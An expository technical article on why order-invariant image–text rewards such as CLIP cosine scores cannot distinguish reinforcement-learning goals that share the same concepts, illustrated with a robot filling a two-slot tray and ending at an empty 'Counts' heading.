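# Goals that order-invariant rewards cannot tell apart

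## Rewards, goals and multisets of concepts

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. An order-invariant reward depends only on which concepts a goal and a scene contain and how often each occurs, not on how the concepts are combined. The instructions "red cube left of blue sphere" and "blue cube left of red sphere" use the same five concepts once each (red, blue, cube, sphere, left of), so a robot gets the same reward for a given scene whichever instruction its user typed.

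Engineers who train robots and other agents often take the reward from an image–text model, which scores how well a picture matches a sentence. Since 2022 researchers have argued that popular models of this kind treat a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. If that is right, an agent that learns from such a score cannot tell certain goals apart, however long it trains. Working out which goals those are takes fairly little mathematics.

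### The tray

To illustrate the definitions, suppose a red cube, a blue cube, a red sphere and a blue sphere lie on a table next to a tray with two slots, left and right as seen from the camera. A robot arm moves one piece at a time from the table into an empty slot, never takes a piece back, and stops when both slots are full. The instruction is "red cube left of blue sphere".

Any of the four pieces can go into the left slot and any of the remaining three into the right, so the tray has 4 × 3 = 12 possible arrangements, exactly one of which fulfils the instruction.

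The camera frames only the tray, not the table. If the table were in view, all four pieces would appear in every picture whatever the robot did, and a reward that only counted colours and shapes would be the same for all twelve trays. Every scene is described using "left of" so that descriptions are comparable. Otherwise, a tray with the red cube on the left and the blue sphere on the right could also be described as "blue sphere right of red cube", which uses a different concept for the same fact.

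### States, actions, rewards and policies

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes it as a loop between an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives the current state of the environment and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and the new state. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

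The contents of the tray's two slots are enough to define the state. With four pieces, there are 21 states: one empty tray, eight half-filled trays and twelve full ones. An action is a choice of piece and slot, so eight actions are available on the empty tray and three on a half-filled one. This is a coarse model of a robot. In the textbook chapter's pick-and-place example, the states are joint angles and velocities and the actions are motor voltages. But the chapter also allows time steps to be arbitrary stages of decision making, and the goals on the tray don't depend on motor voltages.

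A policy gives, for every state, the probability of each available action. To compare policies one needs a measure of success over a whole run, and that measure is the discounted return. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it for a run $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$ of states and actions as

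$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and arriving in $s_{t+1}$. The discount rate $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards worth less than earlier ones. After a task ends, as the tray task does after two placements, all rewards are zero.

Suppose the reward for the tray is 1 if the second placement completes "red cube left of blue sphere" and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a successful run has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a failed run has a return of 0. A robot that picks among the available actions at random has 8 × 3 = 24 equally likely runs. Two of them succeed, because either the cube or the sphere can be placed first. The random policy therefore has an expected return of 0.9 × 2/24 = 0.075.

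An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and there may be many. A robot gets an expected return of 0.9 whether it always sets down the red cube first, always starts with the blue sphere, or tosses a coin to choose between them. All three policies belong to the optimal policy set, which contains every policy that reaches the highest expected return under a given reward in a given environment. Skalse and colleagues average the return over the states in which a run can begin, whereas the textbook chapter defines an optimal policy as one that is best from every state. In the tray example, the definitions differ only in whether the policy must also be optimal from half-filled trays that it never reaches. From here on, "optimal" has the averaged sense.

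The reward is the only part of this model that expresses the designer's goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states that it is critical that "the rewards we set up truly indicate what we want accomplished". An agent that maximises the wrong reward still behaves optimally by the model's standard.

### From a sentence to a reward

A programmer can easily write the tray's reward if the software has access to the identity and position of every piece, but it is much harder with only a camera image. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason for using an image–text model, which is that engineers often cannot specify a reward by hand and learning one from human feedback is expensive. The complaint that such models treat sentences as bags of words goes back to *When and Why Vision-Language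 Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a benchmark built around pairs such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse".

The best-known image–text model is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It consists of two neural networks, called encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers whose fixed length is the same for both encoders. OpenAI trained the encoders together on 400 million captioned images to make each image's vector more similar to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions. Models trained this way are called contrastive image–text models.

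Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert},$$

where the dot product in the numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, which gives a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0. Doubling every entry of a vector changes nothing, because only direction counts. CLIP's vectors have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

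To turn this into a reward for the tray, the engineer runs the sentence "red cube left of blue sphere" through the text encoder once, before training starts, and keeps the resulting vector. After every action the camera takes a picture of the tray, the image encoder turns the picture into a vector, and the cosine of the two vectors is the reward for that step. Rocamonde and colleagues write this as

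$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s) = \frac{\text{CLIP}_L(l) \cdot \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))}{\lVert \text{CLIP}_L(l) \rVert \, \lVert \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s)) \rVert},$$

where $l$ is the goal sentence, $\psi(s)$ is the camera image of state $s$, and the subscripts $L$ and $I$ mark the language encoder and the image encoder. The rest of the learning algorithm stays as it was. Their program stores the camera images in a buffer, sends them through the image encoder in batches, and then makes the ordinary updates to the policy. They used it to train a simulated humanoid from single sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

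Separate encoders process the picture and the goal sentence. The reward depends on the sentence only through one fixed vector, so two sentences with the same vector would give the same reward in every state.

The method has changed little since. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) describes it step by step for OpenAI's original CLIP, using the cosine directly as the reward, and *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) gives the same formula for autonomous driving. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, adds that the goal can be an image instead of a sentence, in which case the cosine compares two images.

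Not everyone uses the bare cosine. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, call it a widely adopted approach but also describe a mixed form. Many tasks come with a sparse reward, 1 on success and 0 otherwise, which gives an agent almost nothing to learn from until it first succeeds by luck. The mixed form keeps that reward and adds the cosine to it with a weight $\rho$:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho \cdot r_t^{\text{vlm}}.$$

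If the task reward already separates the right tray from the wrong ones, an ambiguous cosine may only slow the robot down or mislead it for a while. But when the cosine is the whole reward, nothing else in the training signal can resolve the ambiguity.

Rocamonde and colleagues also tried a refinement with a second sentence, a baseline that describes the scene without the goal ("a humanoid robot", say, next to "a humanoid robot kneeling"). Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the image vector and $\mathbf{g}$ for the goal vector, both scaled to length one, and $L$ for the line through the baseline vector and the goal vector. Their regularised reward is

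$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \alpha \, \text{proj}_L \mathbf{x} + (1 - \alpha)\,\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{g} \rVert^2,$$

where $\text{proj}_L \mathbf{x}$ is the point on the line closest to $\mathbf{x}$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the formula suppresses whatever in the picture lies off that line. At $\alpha = 0$ the plain cosine comes back, because two vectors of length one satisfy $\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{g} \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{g}$.

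A cosine reward scores both half-filled and full trays. The tray calculations instead give every half-filled tray a reward of zero, so the return depends only on the robot's final scene.

### Sequences, multisets and sets

A bag of words, or multiset, keeps the number of times each word occurs but not the order of the words. For example, if "left of" counts as a single concept, the phrase "red cube left of red sphere" is the sequence (red, cube, left of, red, sphere). Its multiset contains red twice, and cube, sphere and left of once each. Its set contains just red, cube, sphere and left of, because repetition doesn't matter in a set.

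"Red cube left of red sphere" and "red sphere left of red cube" contain the same multiset of concepts in a different order. Removing the second "red" from the first phrase gives "red cube left of sphere", which has a different multiset but the same set. A multiset can be represented as a table that counts how often each concept in the vocabulary appears, with zero for absent concepts.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) defines bag-of-words behavior as treating inputs as unordered sets of concepts, and contrasts it with binding, the ability to link each attribute to the object it belongs to. Taken literally, a set would also lose the difference between one red piece and two. A multiset is the more cautious assumption because it loses only how the concepts are combined, so any goals that are indistinguishable as multisets are also indistinguishable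 as sets.

Goals that a reward cannot distinguish form groups, which we can describe with an equivalence relation. An equivalence relation has three properties: everything is related to itself; if $a$ is related to $b$, then $b$ is related to $a$; and if $a$ is related to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, then $a$ is related to $c$. For example, "has the same letters, equally often, as" is an equivalence relation between words. It puts *listen*, *silent* and *enlist* into one group, called an equivalence class, and *google* into another. Each word belongs to exactly one class.

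Whenever a rule assigns an output to each thing, "has the same output as" is an equivalence relation. Skalse and colleagues use this fact to sort reward functions, putting two in the same class when some object computed from them, such as the set of optimal policies, is the same. Near-equality is not an equivalence relation. Suppose three goals have cosines of 0.250, 0.258 and 0.266 with a picture, and scores less than 0.01 apart count as equal. The first goal then matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first does not match the third, so the goals cannot be sorted into separate classes. Exact classes are therefore an idealisation for real image–text scores, which are rarely exactly equal.

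In the tray example, the instruction "red cube left of blue sphere" contains the concepts red, blue, cube, sphere and left of, once each. In the table, three of the twelve full trays have the same concept counts.

| Left slot | Right slot | red | blue | cube | sphere | left of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | blue sphere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue cube | red sphere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
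| red cube | blue cube | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A reward that only counts concepts can still give the tray with two cubes a lower score, because its multiset differs from that of the tray the user asked for. The tray with the blue cube and the red sphere has the same counts as the requested tray, even though the robot has put neither of the requested pieces on it.

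## When two goals have the same reward

Write $b(g)$ for the multiset of concepts in a goal $g$, and $b(s)$ for the multiset of concepts in the scene that the camera shows in state $s$. An order-invariant reward has the form

$$R_g(s) = F(b(s), b(g)),$$

where $F$ is any rule that turns two multisets into a number. Two goals $g$ and $h$ are equivalent under a reward scheme when

$$R_g(s) = R_h(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

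A goal equivalence class consists of all the goals that are equivalent to one another. Equivalent goals must have the same reward in every state, because a difference in a single state might be enough for an agent to learn different behaviour.

If $b(g) = b(h)$, then $F$ has the same two inputs for both goals in every state, so the goals are equivalent. This derivation, like the tray calculations below, is elementary and does not come from a published theorem. Goals with different multisets can still be equivalent unless $F$ separates all multisets, meaning that for any two different goal multisets, $F$ gives different values in at least one state.

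Two goals with different multisets can still have the same reward if the reward rule is coarse. Suppose the reward is 1 when the scene and the goal contain the same colours equally often, and 0 otherwise. Then "red cube left of blue sphere" and "red cube left of blue cube" have the same reward on every tray. This can also happen with a finer rule if the environment lacks the pieces that would distinguish the goals. If the reward is the number of concepts that the goal and the scene share, "green cube left of blue sphere" and "yellow cube left of blue sphere" are equivalent on the tray because no piece is green or yellow. Adding a green cube would end the equivalence. Comparing multisets therefore gives the smallest possible equivalence classes, and the real ones may be larger.

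The definition also works for rewards that don't literally count concepts. For a cosine reward, let $\mathbf{u}_g$ and $\mathbf{u}_h$ be the text vectors of two goals and $\mathbf{v}_s$ the image vector of state $s$, all scaled to length one. The goals are equivalent exactly when

$$(\mathbf{u}_g - \mathbf{u}_h) \cdot \mathbf{v}_s = 0 \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Two text vectors meet this condition if they are identical or if their difference is perpendicular to every image vector. The tray has 21 states, so there are at most 21 different image vectors. If the vectors have 512 entries, that leaves at least 491 dimensions in which the text vectors for two sentences can differ, even widely, without affecting the reward.

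### Ignoring order in the goal or in the scene

A reward has goal-side invariance if replacing the goal with another that has the same multiset never changes the reward, so that $R_g(s) = F(s, b(g))$. It has state-side invariance if the same holds for replacing the scene, so that $R_g(s) = F(b(s), g)$. The order-invariant reward defined above has both properties, but a reward can have only one of them.

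Chen and Wang (2023), in *Neural approximation of Wasserstein distance via a universal architecture*, studied functions of several inputs, each with its own invariance. Their main example is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move the points of one cloud to turn it into another. This distance does not depend on the order in which either cloud's points are listed. They proved that functions of the form $\rho(\phi_1(A_1), \phi_2(A_2))$, where each $\phi_i$ has the invariance of its own input, can approximate any uniformly continuous function of this kind to any accuracy, provided that vectors of fixed length can summarise the inputs closely enough. A CLIP reward also has this form, where $\phi_1$ is the text encoder, $\phi_2$ is the image encoder and $\rho$ is the cosine, and the two encoders need not ignore the same things.

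The table gives invented scores for five of the twelve full trays. Each score applies to two instructions, "red cube left of blue sphere" and "blue cube left of red sphere", because the goal side ignores order in both columns.

| Left slot | Right slot | Only the goal side ignores order | Both sides ignore order |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | blue sphere | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| blue sphere | red cube | 0.29 | 0.29 |
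| blue cube | red sphere | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| red sphere | blue cube | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| red cube | blue cube | 0.24 | 0.24 |

If no other tray scores higher, a robot trained on the first column of scores earns the most by putting the red cube on the left and the blue sphere on the right, for a return of 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.279. A well-trained robot does this for either instruction. The user who typed "red cube left of blue sphere" always gets the right tray, but the user who typed "blue cube left of red sphere" never does, although random placement would succeed one time in twelve. More training doesn't fix this, because it only makes the robot more reliable at the wrong task. If the blue sphere on the left and the red cube on the right had scored highest instead, both users would always get the wrong tray.

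In the last column, the four trays that contain each of the five concepts once have the same score, 0.29. The reward still steers the robot away from two cubes, but it gives no reason to prefer one of these four trays over another. Which one the robot settles on depends on the learning algorithm and on chance.

If a reward has only state-side invariance, the score might be 0.29 on all four trays for the first instruction and 0.27 on all four for the second. The two goals are then not equivalent under the definition, since their rewards differ, but neither reward favours the tray that its user wants. An experimenter can check for the two invariances separately by swapping only the sentence in one test and only the picture in another.

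### The general form of a multiset function

$F$ can be any function of two multisets, but functions of a multiset all share a common form. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that a function on sets whose elements come from a countable universe ignores order if and only if one can write it as

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big).$$

A universe is countable if one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. The function $\phi$ turns each element into a number or vector, the sum combines them, and $\rho$ turns the sum into the output. Any function of this form is order-invariant, because the order of addition doesn't matter. To write a given order-invariant function in this form, one chooses $\phi$ so that different sets have different sums, and then defines $\rho$ to return the right output for each sum.

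The original proof uses $\phi(x) = 4^{-c(x)}$, where $c(x)$ is the element's number. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) noted in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* that this fails for multisets, in which elements can repeat. For example, four copies of element 2 add up to 4/16, the same as one copy of element 1. They repaired the proof by giving each element its own prime number $p(x)$ and setting $\phi(x) = -\log p(x)$. The sum is then minus the logarithm of a product of primes. Because every whole number has only one prime factorisation, the sum determines which elements are present and how many times each appears.

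If red = 2, blue = 3, cube = 5, sphere = 7 and left of = 11, the instructions "red cube left of blue sphere" and "blue cube left of red sphere" both have the product 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2310. "Red cube left of blue cube" has a different product, 1650. The product determines which terms an instruction contains and how many times each appears, but not how they combine.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, had already proved a version for multisets of bounded size with elements from a countable universe. They also pointed out a simpler encoding, the one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the element's own place and 0 everywhere else. Adding up one-hot vectors gives the multiset's table of counts. The tray easily meets the conditions, with five concepts and short sentences. Applying the theorem to each side separately (a derivation, not a published result) shows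 that every order-invariant reward on the tray has the form

$$F(b(s), b(g)) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in b(s)} \phi(x), \; \sum_{y \in b(g)} \psi(y)\Big).$$

This statement is about functions, so it holds however a network is built. If a large transformer happens to ignore word order, the function it computes can also be written this way.

The conditions are harder to meet when elements vary continuously, like shades of red or the feature vectors that a network computes for patches of an image. Zaheer and colleagues proved the uncountable case only for sets of a fixed size and conjectured that it holds in general. Wagstaff and colleagues showed that it does not hold for the continuous functions that neural networks compute. Even on countable sets, some functions need a $\phi$ that is discontinuous at every point if the sum is a single number. If $\phi$ and $\rho$ must be continuous and the sets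 contain up to $M$ real numbers, a sum with $M$ entries can represent every continuous function, but a sum with fewer cannot represent even the maximum.

*Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for some functions, a model with one entry too few has a worst-case error no better than that of a model that always outputs zero. The effect is typically milder. When the same group trained networks to predict the median of a set for the 2019 paper, adding entries stopped improving performance before the number reached $M$, though the number needed grew roughly in line with the size of the set.

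The requirement is larger for vectors. *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* (Sved, Nambiar and Siegel, 2026) proved that $n$ vectors with $d$ entries each need a sum with at least $d(n-1)$ entries, and earlier work had shown that $2nd + 1$ are enough. For five vectors of 500 entries, the minimum is therefore between 2,000 and 5,001. If a single continuous $\phi$ has to serve every possible function, the minimum is $nd$, or 2,500. A model that added five arbitrary vectors of 500 entries into one vector of the same length would merge some multisets. But the words of an instruction come from a finite vocabulary, for which one number can be enough, so the length of CLIP's vectors does not by itself show that goals must merge.

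### How a poor encoding merges more goals

Although a good $\phi$ exists, a trained model may not have found one. Suppose $\phi$ numbers the concepts: red = 1, blue = 2, cube = 3, sphere = 4, left of = 5. "Red cube left of blue cube" adds up to 14, and so does "red cube left of red sphere". These goals have different multisets, and a robot on the tray can fulfil either, but their sums are the same. No choice of $\rho$ can separate them, because $\rho$ receives only the sum. Sved and colleagues use the same observation to prove that a fixed $\phi$ can serve all functions only if no two different multisets share a sum.

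Replacing the sum with an average or a maximum loses other information. According to *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026), neither can separate all multisets, whatever the encoding. Xu and colleagues showed that the average can at best keep the proportions. It merges "red cube, blue sphere" with "red cube, red cube, blue sphere, blue sphere", which is a problem if the user wants two of each. Among sentences of equal length, such as the tray's five-concept instructions, the average need not lose anything more than the sum does. The maximum can at best keep the set, meaning which concepts occur but not how often. Kimura, Shimizu and colleagues (2024), in *On permutation-invariant neural networks*, give PointNet, a network for 3D point clouds, as the best-known example of a network that uses a maximum. A maximum would merge "red cube left of red sphere" with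 the looser "red cube left of sphere", which a blue sphere also satisfies.

Xu and colleagues' experiments show how such a loss affects learning. They trained networks to classify graphs made from Reddit data, giving every node the same features so that only the graph's structure could help. Their network that used sums reached 92.4% accuracy on a two-class task and 57.5% on a five-class task. With averages instead of sums, accuracy was 50.0% and 20.0%, the same as guessing. The average over identical neighbours is the same however many there are, so training could not recover the count.

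Common neural networks have a further weakness when elements vary continuously. Many use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and are therefore made of linear pieces. Reshef and Dym (2025), in *On the (Non) Injectivity of Piecewise Linear Janossy Pooling*, recall a short argument that sums of such features always merge some multisets. If $x$ and $y$ lie on the same linear piece of $\phi$, then

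$$\phi(x) + \phi(y) = \phi\big(\tfrac{x+y}{2}\big) + \phi\big(\tfrac{x+y}{2}\big).$$

If $x$ and $y$ are two shades of red, a light and a dark cube get the same sum as two cubes of the shade halfway between. Reshef and Dym proved that summing over pairs or larger groups does not remove the problem unless each group is the whole multiset. The problem can disappear if the elements of each multiset are always clearly distinct. *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (2025) reports that piecewise linear networks can also separate multisets when the elements come from a finite vocabulary. So for instructions in five fixed concepts, any additional merging comes from the particular weights, not from ReLU itself.

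A $\phi$ that takes pairs of elements can detect interactions that a $\phi$ taking one element at a time would miss. Wagstaff and colleagues give the example of judging whether ingredients go together, where garlic clashes with vanilla. But using pairs does not restore binding once a sentence has become a bag of single concepts, because the pairs from red, blue, cube, sphere and left of include both red with cube and red with sphere, whichever instruction the user typed. Changing the elements does help. If $b$ returned "red cube" and "blue sphere" as whole elements, the instruction with the blue cube and the red sphere would have a different multiset, and the only remaining ambiguity would be which piece goes on the left.

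### Orbits, and the permutations that matter

The classes that come from equal multisets have a standard description in terms of permutations. A permutation rearranges the positions in a sequence, and a sequence's orbit is the set of all sequences that permutations can turn it into. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry*, describe orbits as the equivalence classes into which a group of transformations divides a space. They call a function a maximal invariant if it is constant on each orbit and takes different values on different orbits.

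*Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (Bloem-Reddy and Teh, 2019) explains that the table of counts is a maximal invariant for permutations. A function of the counts, such as a maximum, may give several orbits the same value. A goal equivalence class of an order-invariant reward therefore consists of one or more whole orbits, restricted to the sequences that are goals.

That restriction removes most of an orbit. The five concepts in "red cube left of blue sphere" have 5! = 120 orderings, nearly all of them meaningless, such as "left of red sphere cube blue". Nobody will give a robot that instruction, so the reward for it doesn't matter. Only four orderings have the form colour, shape, left of, colour, shape, and they describe the four trays that tied in the table.

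Some permutations leave the sentence unchanged, such as exchanging the two reds in "red cube left of red sphere". Others change the sentence but not the task. "Red cube beside blue sphere" and "blue sphere beside red cube" are different sequences, but the same trays fulfil both. Let $S(g)$ be the set of states that fulfil $g$. A permutation matters when it turns $g$ into a meaningful goal $h$ with $S(h) \neq S(g)$.

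With "beside", exchanging the two complete descriptions should leave the reward unchanged, and a model with that symmetry built in would not have to learn it from examples. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy note that accounting for a real symmetry can reduce the data a model needs, but that a symmetric model can do much worse than an ordinary one if the assumed symmetry is wrong. This symmetry is wrong for "left of", because the goal describes a different tray after the exchange. With either word, it is also wrong to assume that exchanging only the colours leaves the reward unchanged, because the new goal describes different pieces.

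## What collapses: attributes, spatial relations, roles and counts

A goal equivalence class contains at least every meaningful rearrangement of an instruction. Most rearrangements that matter to a robot's user swap attributes, positions, roles or numbers. The class sizes below come from elementary counting, not from published theorems.

*Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to make a correct caption wrong. An edit can swap two concepts of the same type, replace a concept with a new one, or add a concept. Only a swap keeps the same multiset of words. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, each pair with two matching pictures. Some rearrangements don't fit under attributes, spatial relations,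 roles or counts. For example, *Winoground* pairs "it's a fire truck" with "it's a truck fire", which differ in which word is the main noun.

### Attributes

The goal "a red cube, a blue sphere and a green cylinder" contains three colours and three shapes, which can be paired in 3! = 6 ways. In general, $k$ different attributes can be bound to $k$ different objects, one each, in $k!$ ways, and the user wants only one of these bindings.

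The class is smaller when attributes repeat. If the colours occur $m_1, \ldots, m_r$ times, the number of bindings is

$$\frac{k!}{m_1! \cdots m_r!}.$$

"A red cube, a red sphere and a blue cylinder" belongs to a class of 3!/(2! × 1!) = 3 goals, one for each shape that could be blue. If all the objects are red, there is only one binding, so no information is lost. When shapes also repeat, the formula overcounts the bindings because it treats identical shapes as different. For two cubes and two spheres, with two of the four objects red and two blue, the formula gives 6. There are only three different goals, because the number of red cubes (0, 1 or 2) determines the rest.

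Each additional kind of attribute multiplies the number of goals that share the same multiset of words. For "a small red cube and a large blue sphere", there are two ways to assign the colours and two ways to assign the sizes, so three other goals have the same multiset.

Some of these bindings may be meaningless. One test pair from Yuksekgonul and colleagues swaps the attributes in "the crouched cat and the open door", which produces a goal nobody would give a robot. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, where all 24 combinations make sense. Coloured blocks are close to the worst case for an order-invariant reward, because swapping their colours gives another sensible goal.

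The same confusion can occur when a goal names only one object and so has no attributes to exchange, because the attributes it names may belong to different objects in the scene. Suppose the instruction is "red cube" and the reward is the number of concepts that the instruction and the tray share. Eight of the twelve full trays contain both red and a cube, and get the full reward of 2. Six of these contain a red cube, and the other two hold the blue cube and the red sphere, in either order. A robot that chooses uniformly at random among the eight therefore fails a quarter of the time.

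### Spatial relations

"Left of" and "right of" are converse relations, so if one piece is left of another, the second is right of the first. Every arrangement of two pieces therefore has two descriptions.

| Arrangement | Description with "left of" | Description with "right of" |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube on the left | red cube left of blue sphere | blue sphere right of red cube |
| Blue sphere on the left | blue sphere left of red cube | red cube right of blue sphere |

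The two descriptions in each column have the same multiset of words, so a reward with goal-side invariance gives them the same reward function, even though they describe opposite arrangements. The two in each row describe the same goal, but such a reward may give them different reward functions.

Requiring synonyms to have the same reward doesn't repair this if the reward is still order-invariant. The two descriptions in each column have the same multiset, so they already have the same reward, and the new requirement makes the rewards of the two columns equal. All four descriptions then have the same reward, which can no longer depend on which piece goes on the left.

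Swapping the pieces or replacing "left" with "right" makes no difference to the scene's multiset. If the multiset lists both relations, it contains "left of" and "right of" once each, whichever piece is on the left. Describing trays only with "left of" also gives both arrangements the same multiset, but it makes one of two synonymous goals match less well. A tray with the red cube on the left and the blue sphere on the right shares five concepts with "red cube left of blue sphere" but only four with "blue sphere right of red cube". If the program requires five shared concepts for success, the second user's robot never succeeds.

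Lewis and colleagues trained text encoders that ignore word order by construction, so their results can test this reasoning. For a picture of a cube behind a sphere, the candidate captions were "cube behind sphere", "sphere behind cube", "cube in front of sphere" and two captions that named an absent shape. An encoder that adds up word vectors gives "cube behind sphere" and "sphere behind cube" the same score. The picture also gives no basis for preferring "behind" to "in front of", because it shows a sphere in front of a cube too. The encoder should therefore choose each relation half the time and be right in half of the cases where it chooses "behind", for an accuracy of 25%. Two thirds of its errors should have the wrong relation word and one third the wrong order. Lewis and colleagues measured an accuracy of 25.5% for this encoder on held-out combinations, with the wrong relation word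 in 66% of its errors and the wrong order in 34%.

Sensitivity to word order is necessary to sort the four descriptions correctly, but not sufficient. Let $p = 1$ if the sentence names the red cube first and $p = -1$ if it names the blue sphere first. Let $q = 1$ for "left of" and $q = -1$ for "right of". The red cube belongs on the left exactly when $pq = 1$. Suppose a score adds the two, as $\alpha p + \beta q + c$. For both pairs of synonymous descriptions to have equal scores, we need $\alpha + \beta = -\alpha - \beta$ and $\alpha - \beta = -\alpha + \beta$, which is possible only if $\alpha = \beta = 0$. The encoder therefore has to combine the order of the nouns with the relation word instead of registering each separately.

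In a small experiment consistent with this, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained miniature contrastive models on "images" that were rows of ten pixels with one or two objects. When all captions for two objects used "left of", a single-layer text encoder handled pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. When the captions used both relations, it failed: the two best-scoring captions named the right objects but were not the two synonymous captions. Adding a second layer solved the problem, and the researchers concluded that one layer has too little capacity. The argument about $p$ and $q$ suggests what the single layer lacked, although a transformer layer can do more than add.

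Yamamoto and colleagues also produced a scene-side collapse on purpose. In the trained image encoder, one component gave most weight to whichever object was on the right. When they removed the influence of position on these weights, the model could still recognise which objects were present, but its accuracy at telling left from right dropped to about 50%, the same as guessing. Contrastive models can therefore learn this distinction, at least in this simplified setting.

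A real text encoder such as CLIP can give nearly the same vector to descriptions with different multisets of words, and so lose distinctions that a bag of words would keep. *What's left can't be right* (2023) found that CLIP's vectors hardly differ between a horse on the left of a tree and a horse on its right, whereas those for "horse" and "tree" clearly differ. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) applied the same probe to CLIP's internal vectors and to plain word counts, to measure how much information about such changes each retains. For spatial relations, the score was 0.359 for word counts and 0.066 for CLIP. For colours, CLIP scored higher than word counts once leftover mentions of the old colour were removed.

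The way people write captions may be part of the reason. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that "left" and "right" are the hardest spatial relations for image–text models, and that they are also ambiguous, because the reader may not know whose perspective the writer is using. Annotators prefer "next to", which fits both arrangements, so a model can't learn the difference from it.

One way to avoid both the merging and the splitting is to translate instructions into a fixed list of facts. *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) does this for DECSTR, a simulated robot arm that learns to arrange three blocks. Its goals are lists of nine yes-or-no facts, such as whether the red block is above the green one, and a separate network learns to turn sentences into these lists. "Put red above green" and "put green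 below red" correspond to the same fact. Each fact is a single element that includes both blocks and their order, so swapping the blocks changes the goal.

### Roles

Textbooks usually illustrate a bag of words with a role inversion. Stanford NLP's *Term frequency and weighting* notes that "Mary is quicker than John" and "John is quicker than Mary" are identical in this representation. The same is true of "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog". Verbs with more participants have larger classes. In "the dog brings the cat to the horse", any of the three animals could fill any of the three roles, so the class contains 3! = 6 different events.

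Often, most of the goals that an order-invariant reward cannot tell apart make no sense, because the participants cannot fill the roles. In "the child gives the cup to the robot", the cup can neither give nor receive, so only two of the six role assignments make sense. "The horse is eating the grass" has no sensible inversion, and Lewis and colleagues point out that a model can reject "the grass eating a horse" without looking at the picture. An order-invariant reward loses nothing here, because no user will want the grass to eat the horse.

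Nothing is lost with symmetric relations either, because "the dog meets the cat" and "the cat meets the dog" describe the same event. Some relations are only partly symmetric. In "the dog sits between the cat and the horse", swapping the cat and the horse leaves the event unchanged, but swapping the dog and the cat does not. If $n$ different participants fill $n$ roles and $h$ of the $n!$ rearrangements (including the one that moves nobody) leave the event unchanged, the class contains $n!/h$ different events. This gives 2/1 = 2 for "chases", 2/2 = 1 for "meets", and 6/2 = 3 for "between".

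Whether a relation is symmetric also determines how many facts a list like DECSTR's needs. *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation* (2020) counts one fact per pair of objects for a symmetric relation, which is $M(M-1)/2$ for $M$ objects, and twice as many for a relation that isn't symmetric, one for each order. For three blocks, "close" needs three facts and "above" needs six.

Verbs also have converses. "The cat is chased by the dog" describes the same event as "the dog chases the cat" but has a different multiset of words. It has the same multiset as "the dog is chased by the cat", which describes a different event. Together with "the cat chases the dog", these sentences form the same two-by-two pattern as the four descriptions with "left of" and "right of".

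### Counts

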